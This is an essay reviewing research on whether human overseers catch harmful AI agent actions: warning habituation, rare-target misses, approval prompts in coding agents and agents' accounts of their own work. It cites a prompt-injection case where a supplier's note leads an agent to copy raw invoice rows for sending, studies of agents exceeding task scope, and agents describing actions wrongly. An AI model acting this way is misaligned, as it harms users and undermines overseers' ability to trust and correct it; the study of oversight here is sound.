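Chrome's users may also have grown tired of being asked again on every visit. The most common certificate error accounted for 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and people continued past it 82% of the time, typically in under two seconds. Expired certificates accounted for 18%, and people continued past those warnings 57% of the time, taking about a second longer. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as fatigue. But people may also have learned that the common error was harmless on sites they used every day, and the researchers did not track whether individuals' responses changed.

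### Habituation over days and weeks

In the first experiment of *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed 15 people over five consecutive days. Each day, participants spent about half an hour in a brain scanner, looking at pictures of security warnings and ordinary software while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Each of 40 warnings appeared four times a day. Half always looked the same, while the others changed each time, with a symbol, a red background or one of two animations.

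Attention fell with repetition. People looked at an average of 9.1 points in each picture on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth, and activity in visual areas of the brain also declined. Within a day, each repetition lowered the number of points by about 0.31 for warnings that stayed the same and 0.20 for those that changed. A night without warnings raised it by about 0.37, so people recovered only partly before the next session. Recovery was no greater for the changing warnings.

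The subject of a message seems to do little to stop attention from fading. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) showed 22 people pictures of warnings and ordinary software screens six times each. Some parts of the brain responded more strongly to the warnings, but in those areas the response weakened at a similar rate for both kinds of picture. Areas associated with mind-wandering became more active. The participants had nothing at stake, though, and a warning about a person's own files might hold their attention for longer.

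Vance and colleagues' second experiment tested whether fading attention changes what people do. For three weeks, 102 students used their own phones to download three apps each weekday from an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store displayed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four forbidden permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and the students had to pass a quiz on these four before starting. They saw about five permission screens a day, and more than a third included a forbidden permission.

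Students whose screens always looked the same refused 87% of the forbidden requests at the start and 55% at the end. For students whose screens changed among 16 designs, the refusal rate fell from 87% to 76%. Changing the appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline.

Forgetting the rules is unlikely to explain the rest. At the end, students rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7 and about the harmless ones at 2.0. They may still have come to care less about the rules, because the researchers had checked that every app was safe and students who ignored a warning suffered no harm. Both groups had this experience, so it does not explain the difference between them. Because Vance and colleagues analysed only the responses to forbidden permissions, they cannot rule out that the changing screens made students warier of every app without making them better at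 telling the risky ones from the rest.

Design made a large difference, which counts against the view that repetition wears out attention however a request is presented, but it did not stop the decline. The students also saw only about 70 screens in three weeks, and a developer may answer that many approval prompts in a day. At that rate, a designer will soon run out of ways to make the prompts look new.

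One experiment casts doubt on whether sending people fewer requests would help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an AI agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants had to approve or refuse each action. Others first set rules telling the agent to allow, ask about or never take certain kinds of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. The share of excessive actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in the group with rules. These participants had mostly told the agent to ask, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in their group.

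If repetition were the main problem, fewer prompts should have helped. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and the groups differed in other ways. People who had already set rules may have felt they had dealt with the danger.

### Rare targets

Over a long session, overseers also learn how rarely anything is wrong. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The pictures were equally clear, but people gave up sooner when they expected to find nothing.

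After later experiments, Wolfe's group attributed most of this effect to a higher threshold for reporting a target, with little loss of sensitivity. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that much of the effect disappeared in their version of the task when people could correct their last answer. Some participants had apparently seen the target but pressed the usual key out of habit. A developer who has just approved 99 requests could easily make the same mistake on the hundredth, and a few seconds to cancel would let them correct it.

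Informal evidence about agents comes from an online game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some are threats. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed about 409,000 of their decisions. Roughly 34% of the commands were threats, far more than in real work. Players missed a third of the threats overall but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to delete everything on the disk. This vigilance also led them to refuse safe commands. For example, they refused `rm -rf dist/`, a routine command that deletes a program's build files, 45% of the time.

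Even players who were looking for threats did not read everything. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, which runs a script stored in the project. The agent's log, displayed just above the request, showed that this script sent data to an outside server, yet players approved the command 65% of the time. They also missed more threats towards the end of a game, although they may have been hurrying because the game was timed.

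### Overridden alerts in medicine

Hospitals have dealt with fading attention for years, because their prescribing software interrupts clinicians with alerts about allergies, doses and drug interactions. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites research in which clinicians overrode more than 90% of alerts. It argues that clinicians see so many false alerts that they override alerts out of habit and miss the ones that matter.

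*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports quite different figures. It covers 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024 about patients whose genes affect how their bodies process certain common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts, and the rate was 40% in both the first and the last year. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4% for patients who had not. This looks like judgment, since a patient who has already taken the drug without trouble is less of a worry. However, even the busiest year had only about 600 of these alerts, so they are weak evidence about how clinicians respond to alerts that appear all day.

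*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts led to the prescription being intercepted 96.9% of the time, warnings 54.2% and reminders 1.0%. The hospital reserved the stronger levels for more serious problems, so the reminders may have failed because they were seldom worth acting on, rather than because they were presented less forcefully. There were more than 52,000 reminders, which must still have taken up a good deal of attention.

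### One dangerous command in every session

The largest test of attention to approval prompts comes from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited to do coding work in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

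The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Claude Code's automated classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

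People rarely caught what the software missed. They refused only 5% of the commands that the check allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

People also did worse in longer sessions, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. This resembles the decline that monitoring researchers would predict, but the study does not establish that attention faded.

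Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the command's position was random. This matters because people who approve everything without reading get through more prompts, so they are more likely to have answered 50 before the dangerous one appears. The catch rate would then fall with the number of prompts even if each person's attention stayed constant. Showing the command at a random minute of the session would not solve this, because these people would still have answered more prompts by then. The researchers would need to pick the number of preceding prompts at random for each tester, and account for testers who finished before reaching it.

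Even if the decline is real, it explains few of the misses. Had all the testers done as well as those who met the command early, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, a difference of 36 out of 910 misses. Testers were already missing most of the commands at the start of the session. Some testers' attention may have faded before they arrived, since the brain-scan experiment found that people recover only partly overnight. Vance and colleagues also cite a 2013 experiment in which people dismissed a rapid series of identical messages, and only 14% noticed immediately when the content changed.

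The testers also had little reason to care, because they were working on someone else's code in an environment that existed only for the study. In an earlier laboratory study that Akhawe and Felt discuss, 46% of participants said they had dismissed a browser warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers could have understood the command and reasoned that it had nothing of value to destroy. But knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful than usual.

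It is also unclear how many of the testers could recognise a dangerous command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post by Willison (2026) with the same title as Anthropic's article, notes that the article calls them "paid professional testers" while its chart calls them "paid developers". Players of the online game caught 88% of obviously destructive commands, so many people interested in programming can evidently spot one when they are looking for it. This makes ignorance only slightly less likely as an explanation for the testers' 13.6%, because the players chose to play and may have been more expert.

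Anthropic does not report how often testers refused harmless commands, so their sensitivity is unknown. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, their *d′* would be about 0.8, which is poor but better than guessing. If they refused 14%, they could not tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

### Why people reject plans but approve prompts

Anthropic also reports that in ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported five months earlier in its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

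The contrast could arise even if users paid equal attention to plans and commands. A user who rejects 90% of bad proposals and 2% of good ones would reject 39% of plans if 42% of them needed changing, but only 3% of commands if 1% of them were bad. These base rates are invented but plausible. A plan can be wrong because the user wanted something else, and rejecting it may be the normal way to ask for a revision. The study of paid testers is better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because its planted command had an agreed right answer.

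The approval rate also leaves out people who have stopped answering prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched the prompts off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that users' review of actions played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Better presentation might help users who see such prompts, but not those who have turned them off.

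Comparing how the same person treats different outputs avoids some of these problems. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 67% among less careful code reviewers, not a significant difference. General carelessness cannot explain why developers who review code carefully approve actions without close review.

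The content of the request may be part of the explanation. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other kinds of sensitive action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. This supports the communication view, although people who inspect diffs may simply be more thorough about risky actions too. Despite the higher stakes, developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approvals without close review than others did, for six of the seven kinds of action. All of these findings are based on developers' own reports of their behavior.

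### Measurements that would separate the causes

A wrong approval looks the same in the log whether the person failed to notice the command, failed to understand it or did not care. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these causes by recording the gaze, heart activity, actions and own accounts of 36 people who completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault. Participants readily identified faults that caused a visible failure, but they often missed faults that passed the available checks, and remained confident. Some had run only generic checks, and others had seen evidence of the fault but misinterpreted it.

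Anthropic's study could be repeated with an eye tracker to record whether each tester looked at the dangerous command. Immediately after the tester answered, the researchers would ask what the command would have done and why the tester approved it.

| What the tester did before approving | Likely cause of the miss |
|---|---|
| Never looked at the command | Attention |
| Looked at it but could not say what it would do | Comprehension |
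| Knew what it would do but thought nothing of value was at risk | Motivation |
| Meant to refuse it but pressed the wrong key | A slip |

Neither measurement is perfect. People can look at words without taking them in, and Dissanayake and colleagues warn that gaze and other signals are ambiguous on their own. People also invent reasons for what they did. A firmer test of motivation would give half of the testers, chosen at random, something to lose, such as a bonus that a dangerous command would wipe out. If those testers caught many more dangerous commands than the others, much of the 86% miss rate would have come from the artificial setting.

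The researchers would also randomly assign how many prompts came before the dangerous one and whether the prompts kept changing their appearance. If design can hold attention, testers with changing prompts should do as well after 50 prompts as after five. If repetition dulls attention regardless of design, they should end up as inattentive as testers whose prompts stay the same. The app-store experiment suggests that changing the prompts would slow the decline but not prevent it. The researchers would have to count refusals of harmless commands as well.

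## Whether people must understand an output to act well on it

An eye tracker could show that the developer read every word of the request to delete `data/cache`, but not that the developer understood what would be lost. People do not always have to understand a warning to respond to it properly, although comprehension is a required stage in communication models and much of the advice on writing warnings is based on them. In the phishing experiment, at least three Firefox users escaped the false websites without having understood the warning. A large experiment at Google suggests that comprehension may matter surprisingly little for some warnings, but studies of people who check an AI agent's work suggest that it does matter for that task.

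### Rewriting Chrome's connection warning

Chrome users continued past most certificate warnings, which tell them that their connection to a website may not be secure. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) describe an attempt to change this in *Improving SSL Warnings* (SSL is an older name for the technology that secures the connection). They wanted people to make an informed decision or, failing that, to stay away from the site.

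An informed user would know that the attacker is on the network between the user and the website, so it doesn't matter whether the site itself is trustworthy. The attacker could read what the user keeps on that site but not the files on the user's computer. A warning on a bank's site should also worry the user more than one on an obscure site, because banks rarely make the configuration mistakes that cause false alarms.

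The team followed the rules of warning research, which call for text that is simple, brief, specific and free of jargon. They removed words such as "certificate", which lowered the reading level from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh, and they named things an attacker might steal, such as passwords and credit card details. The rules conflict, since nobody can explain the whole threat in a sentence or two. The team chose to be brief, reasoning that people often read none of a long text.

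They then collected 7,537 survey responses, each answering one question about a picture of a warning with either the new text or the existing text from one of four browsers. One question asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email might get malware on their computer or have their email read by a hacker. The share who chose correctly was 37.7% with Chrome's old text and 49.2% with the new text. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the new text improved on the old only by no longer misleading people.

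The new text did not measurably improve people's understanding of what data was at risk. When the warning concerned Bank of America's website, 18% of those who saw the new text correctly chose bank statements, while 65% thought a hacker could see everything on the list, including documents on their own computer. Respondents rightly considered an attack more likely on a banking site than on a film site, whichever text they saw.

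A field experiment with users of Chrome's pre-release versions tested a warning's wording separately from its visual design. Each version of the warning appeared more than 4,000 times.

| Text | Design | Share of warnings heeded |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new wording raised the share of warnings that users heeded by about one percentage point, and the new design raised it by another 26. The design used a bright blue button to leave the site and a plain link to continue, which appeared only after a click on "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this opinionated design, because even someone who reads nothing can tell which choice the browser recommends. When Chrome released the grey version to everyone, the share of warnings heeded rose from 37% to 62%, and about four months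 later it was still 61%. Novelty therefore explains little of the gain, though most users saw at most one such warning a month, far fewer than the approval prompts a developer sees.

These results show that behaviour can change a great deal even when comprehension hardly improves. They don't show that comprehension is useless, because the experiment could not reveal what well-informed users would have done. In *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020) reported a similar result for warnings about misleading news sites. They tested eight full-page designs on 238 online workers, many of whom turned to another source of information. Some designs informed people well and others conveyed a risk of harm, but neither understanding nor fear accounted for the change in behaviour. Kaiser and colleagues suspect that people may have switched sources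 simply to avoid the nuisance of getting past the warning.

Later research at Google suggests that comprehension plays a part in the problems that remain with browser warnings. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (Malkin, Egelman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 people as they encountered real warnings in Chrome or Firefox. According to the summary on Google Research's page for Adrienne Porter Felt, people had many reasons for heeding or ignoring a warning, which depended on the situation, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. Further progress would have to come from clearing up a range of small misunderstandings.

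### Steering and informing

Chrome's new design steered people toward one answer by making it easier and more attractive, without helping them tell a dangerous connection from a harmless one. In signal detection theory, steering moves people's threshold for choosing an answer, while informing them raises their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell the cases apart. Chrome's records did not distinguish real attacks from false alarms, so nobody knows whether sensitivity changed. Some people may have left safe websites because they never found the link to continue, although Google's help pages had received no complaints about this.

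Suppose again that an overseer answers 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. Count each refusal of a harmless request as 1 unit of harm and each approval of a harmful one as 50. Approving everything then does 1,000 units of harm. If a redesigned prompt leads people to refuse 60% of all requests, but they get no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, they stop 12 harmful actions and 588 harmless ones, for a total of 988 units. The redesign stops more than half of the harmful actions but reduces total harm by only 1.2%. The careful overseer from the earlier example, who caught 18 harmful requests and wrongly refused 10 harmless ones, does 110 units of harm.

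Steering is a good tool when the designer already knows the right answer for nearly every case in the class. Phishing warnings meet this condition because nearly all of them are correct. Connection warnings meet it less well because so many are false alarms, which is a good reason for Felt and colleagues to keep ranking comprehension above adherence. A coding agent's makers could safely steer people away from a command that wipes the whole disk, but not from deleting a cache folder, because that is usually fine and the exceptions depend on what is in the folder.

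### Code that looks fine

Nobody can steer a reviewer of finished work towards the right answer, because the review is meant to find out whether the work is right. Dissanayake and colleagues studied this situation with 36 people aged 19 to 35, who all knew at least basic Python. Each person completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that visibly failed for the third, in an order that varied from person to person.

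The agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit it, run it on their own inputs, question the agent, and reopen the list of requirements. They had to run a set of automatic checks and could submit the code only once it passed. Participants were told explicitly in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. The checks missed silent defects but caught visible failures, and a comment beside the failed check named the problem.

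In the billing task, for example, the program had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's faulty version left out cancelled charges correctly but did not subtract refunds. For a member who had paid $40 and received a $40 refund, it gave a total of $40 instead of zero.

Someone could check this code in several ways without finding the fault. Running the supplied example again would reveal nothing, and neither would asking the agent to check its work in general terms. Testing a cancelled charge is a sensible idea, since the requirements mention cancellations, but the program handled those correctly. The participant had to try a charge with an equal refund, realise that $40 was the wrong answer, correct the code and test it again. (Reading the code closely could also reveal the fault.)

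One outcome was lost, which left 71 silent-defect tasks. The table follows them through these stages.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Why others stopped before it |
|---|---|---|
| Participant received code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 | 6 relied on the required check |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 | 23 made only generic checks |
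| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 tested for a different fault |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 misinterpreted the evidence |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 did not manage to repair it |

Participants fixed two more defects in another way, at least one of them by reading the code. That brings the total to 28 of 71, or 39%.

Laziness explains very little of this, because participants did extra checking in more than nine tasks out of ten. The largest loss came when people had to think of something that could be wrong. They did so in only 40 of the 65 tasks with an extra check, whereas 86% to 88% of the tasks that reached each later stage passed it. If 90% of the people who made an extra check had made a relevant one, and had then done as well as the others, the main route would have resolved about 54% of the defects instead of 37%. Getting everyone to interpret revealing evidence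 correctly would have raised the figure from 37% to only about 43%.

Everything on the screen was legible, and the message that the checks had passed was true. People concluded too much from it because they had not worked out which requirements the checks left untested. This is a failure of comprehension, but it differs from failing to understand a warning, and a clearer statement that the checks had passed would not have helped.

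### Confidence and the moment of checking

Participants who missed a defect seldom suspected they had. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the silent defect survived, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when participants had fixed the defect. In the hardest task, merging overlapping gym classes, the agent's code wrongly merged classes that ran back to back. Only one of twelve participants fixed this, yet average confidence on the task was 4.1. Nine of twelve fixed the defect in the billing task, where average confidence was 4.5.

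Time was a better guide to whether participants had dealt with the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the difference must be time spent on the repair. They also had some sense of how thorough they had been, rating their thoroughness at 4.1 when they succeeded and 3.5 when they failed. An employer deciding which reviews to repeat might therefore learn more by asking reviewers how they checked the work than by asking whether they are sure.

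Other programmers show the same unjustified confidence. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 programmers short functions, each with an assertion (a line of code stating what must be true of the result). The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, which implies a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.6. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They took 123 seconds on average to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one.

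Kaufman and colleagues also listened to ten programmers reason aloud. For most of the assertions that people had found easy, the reader could match each piece against the requirements, which made a missing condition easy to notice. When the programmers relied partly on a feeling that an assertion was right or wrong, they were mistaken in 7 of 12 cases.

Before the main experiment in the coding study, Dissanayake and colleagues asked 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted AI output without much thought. The interviewees said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, and when the system had been doing well. Some did this on purpose, while others realized only afterwards that they had done it, as when an AI system had cited an article that didn't exist. One said they hardly look at what an agent is doing as long as the result works.

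These accounts fit the view that people weigh the effort of a check against its value. Where they go wrong is in judging when to stop. One participant in the main study ran the supplied tests and the automatic checks and, when both passed, "assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example did not include the same word in upper and lower case, although the requirements mentioned this, and found the defect by testing that case. In terms of the checking rule, the first participant greatly overestimated *d*, the chance that the check would reveal a fault. By definition, the obvious checks do not reveal a silent defect, so *d* is zero for those checks.

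Experience with hidden faults can improve this judgment. Participants learned their results after the first round, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make an extra check than before (91% against 92%), but their checks were more often relevant and they interpreted the evidence better. Their confidence barely changed. Practice with the interface and tasks may also have contributed to the improvement.

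A visible failure seemed to make participants more attentive, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one task with correct code came in between. One success might have been enough to restore their trust in the agent.

That would matter if it held up, but the evidence is weak. The 11 tasks came from only six people and varied widely in difficulty, although the difference remained after adjusting for difficulty. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure fixed about 39%. If the benefit of a visible failure had just worn off, the rate after a correct task should have returned to about 39%. The fall to 9% means either that a success after a failure makes people less careful than they were at the start, or that the result was due to chance in a small group.

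The tasks were also short, the faults were planted, and some participants said they would have checked more if anything had depended on the result. Still, a survey of working developers suggests that silent defects are a familiar problem. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 99.1% of 116 respondents said they had at least once accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. A quarter said they thoroughly read every line before running such code. Most checked it by running it and looking at the output, and only 26.7% used unit tests, which test parts of a program separately.

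### Commands and their effects

Someone answering an approval prompt often lacks the facts needed to decide, however well they understand the words, whereas a reviewer of finished code at least has the code. The 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent products, include many examples. In 158 of the reports someone suffered actual harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

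In the 31 reports where the prompt did not show a command's effect, some commands were hard to read. For instance, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. Codex requested approval for a dense script of several commands, and the user chose an option to stop being asked about the editing command. Other commands were short but did not show what they would do. A developer can understand the command `python3 setup.py` without knowing its effect, because it runs whatever the script contains.

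Software that judges commands by their text has the same difficulty. In 52 reports, an automatic filter failed because it checked a command's wording and not its effect. For example, a filter that blocks `rm` doesn't stop a Python program from deleting the same file. This is good evidence that the difficulty comes partly from information missing from the command, which more careful reading can't recover.

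The reports cannot show how often prompts fail, because people post when an agent erases their work but not when a prompt prevents the loss. They may also never report a prompt that misled them without causing obvious damage. Some of the reported damage was serious, though. Of the reports that indicate whether recovery was possible, 40% describe losses that nobody could fully reverse.

Developers seem partly aware of the gap. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behave, yet 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. One practitioner they interviewed had approved an action, and the agent then did something the practitioner hadn't expected.

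*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes asking the user after a command runs instead of before. A modified file system keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files and lists which files the command changed, deleted or renamed. The user then decides whether to keep the result. In the running example, the developer would see the names of the deleted measurement files instead of the words "Clear temporary files". The system still has to ask before letting an agent read files that contain passwords, because the agent can't be made to unsee them. The developer also has to recognise the measurement files in a list that may be long.

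### Requests that state the consequence

Even a full account of one action may leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the request is wrong because of how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

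An experiment with 80 unpaid volunteers compared four ways of presenting such requests. Each person used one of them for 12 decisions, half of which involved a violation of the user's instructions. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them in a statement of what the action would do. In the invoice case, the statement was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The statement was linked to the relevant steps in the log, and the user still had to decide whether the action broke the instructions.

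| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Instructions, log and consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

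Here, unlike in the Chrome study, comprehension and decisions improved together. Sensitivity increased from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the consequence. The threshold also fell, from about 0.75 to 0.19, so people objected more readily. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the lower threshold accounts for roughly two-thirds of the fall in harmful approvals, and the higher sensitivity accounts for the rest. The lower threshold helped in an experiment where half of the requests were harmful. In ordinary use, where hardly any are, it would mostly produce needless refusals.

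Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of stating the consequence, tested by comparing the third and fourth presentations, is much less certain. People approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence. After adjustment, the approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Comprehension was 5.1 points higher, but that interval also included zero. People were about five seconds faster, with an interval that only just excluded zero.

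Only 20 people used each presentation, and the researchers had not registered their analyses in advance. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either presentation, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain them. It seems reasonable to conclude that people need the relevant facts, and that arranging those facts around the consequence probably saves them some effort. A larger study is needed to determine whether it also improves their decisions.

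The participants also had the advantage that every statement of a consequence was correct. In a separate test, the software meant to produce these statements detected 107 of 120 violations. A user who has learned to rely on the statements might approve the 13 missed violations more readily than a user reading a plain log would. The experiment did not test how people respond to a wrong or missing statement.

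### Understanding an action and wanting it

People also approve actions that go beyond the task when the requests should be easy to understand. In the simulated day that Yan studied, each approval request described the agent's action in ordinary language and included the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants who decided on every action still approved 40% of those that went beyond the task. Of these 34 people, 12 let the agent read private messages, 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet, and 30 let it call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do.

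Misunderstanding the words probably doesn't explain these approvals. Some participants may not have compared the action with the task, and showing the original instructions beside each request, as in the invoice experiment, could help them do so. Others may have thought the action was a good idea. Yan distinguishes what the task authorised from what the person wanted, and counts actions as excessive based only on what the task authorised. Many of those approvals may have been correct if judged by what the person wanted.

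This limits how much a designer can help the overseer. The designer could use the request to inform the developer that `data/cache` contains three files of measurements with no backup, and could make "no" the easier answer for anyone who isn't sure. But the developer may have finished with those measurements and want the space. Only someone who knows what the measurements are for can decide whether to keep them.

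## Whether overseers can rely on a system's account of its own work

Suppose the agent gives a fuller description when it asks to delete `data/cache`, saying that the files are temporary, the program will rebuild them, and nothing else uses the folder. The developer understands this plain description of the consequences, but it is wrong because the agent never looked inside the folder.

### When the system writes the message

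The wrong description is interference in Cranor's sense, except that it comes from the system the developer is supposed to judge. It can occur without deceit, because an agent that has mistaken measurements for temporary files will make the same mistake in its description as in its command.

Google's team could write one browser warning with fixed wording, test it on thousands of people and know what every user would see. The suspicious website had no part in writing it. An agent, however, describes its own work and writes a new description for each request. The wording, amount of detail and apparent confidence vary, so nobody can test every description in advance. A language model also writes wrong descriptions as fluently as right ones.

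How much should the developer learn from such a description? Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful before the developer reads anything, *a* the chance that the agent describes a harmless action as safe, and *b* the chance that it describes a harmful one as safe. After a description that calls the action safe, the chance of harm is

*pb* / [*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*]

A developer learns nothing from a report that an action is safe if the system is equally likely to give that report for harmless and harmful actions. Suppose 2% of an agent's file deletions are harmful. If the agent calls every deletion safe, it is right 98% of the time, but its reports are worthless as evidence. If it calls 98% of harmless deletions and 90% of harmful ones safe, a report of safety lowers the chance of harm only from 2% to 1.8%. Suppose the developer instead sees a list of affected files that have no backup,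 and the list is empty for 98% of harmless deletions and 10% of harmful ones. An empty list lowers the chance of harm to 0.2%. An account is useful to the extent that it differs when something is wrong, and a good record of accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Explanations and thinking first

When a system explains its answers, people tend to rely on it more without getting better at telling its correct recommendations from its incorrect ones, according to the summary of research in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026). Researchers had hoped that explanations would help people catch a system's mistakes. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this by having people classify product reviews as positive or negative and answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's advice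 whether it was right or wrong.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to make people think before taking a system's advice. Participants decided which ingredient of a meal to replace. Some had to choose before seeing the system's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People liked the most effective designs least, and the designs mainly helped those who enjoy effortful thinking.

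Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran a larger test with a language model, in which 400 online workers answered two difficult law school questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common. One group saw the plain advice, a second saw it with a reminder to verify it, a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

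The table covers the law school questions on which the advice differed from a participant's first answer. The last column gives *d′*, calculated from the published rates.

| What participants saw | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 44% | 34% | 0.3 |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.7 |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.4 |
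| Reasoning without the final answer | 63% | 42% | 0.5 |

Highlighting and withholding the answer both led people to reject more wrong advice, but also more right advice, so much of the change came from people objecting more readily. Only the disclaimer produced a statistically significant improvement in the balance between the two, and no design did so on the bean estimates. When people had to calculate the suggested number themselves, they more often ignored it altogether, whether it was good or bad, and took nearly twice as long over the advice relative to their first estimate.

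People in the group with plain advice committed to an answer before they saw the advice, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for overseers, and still switched to wrong advice 56% of the time. They might have done worse without answering first, but the experiment had no group that skipped this step. The questions were also hard (people got 36% right alone), and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer.

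### Reviewing an agent's trace

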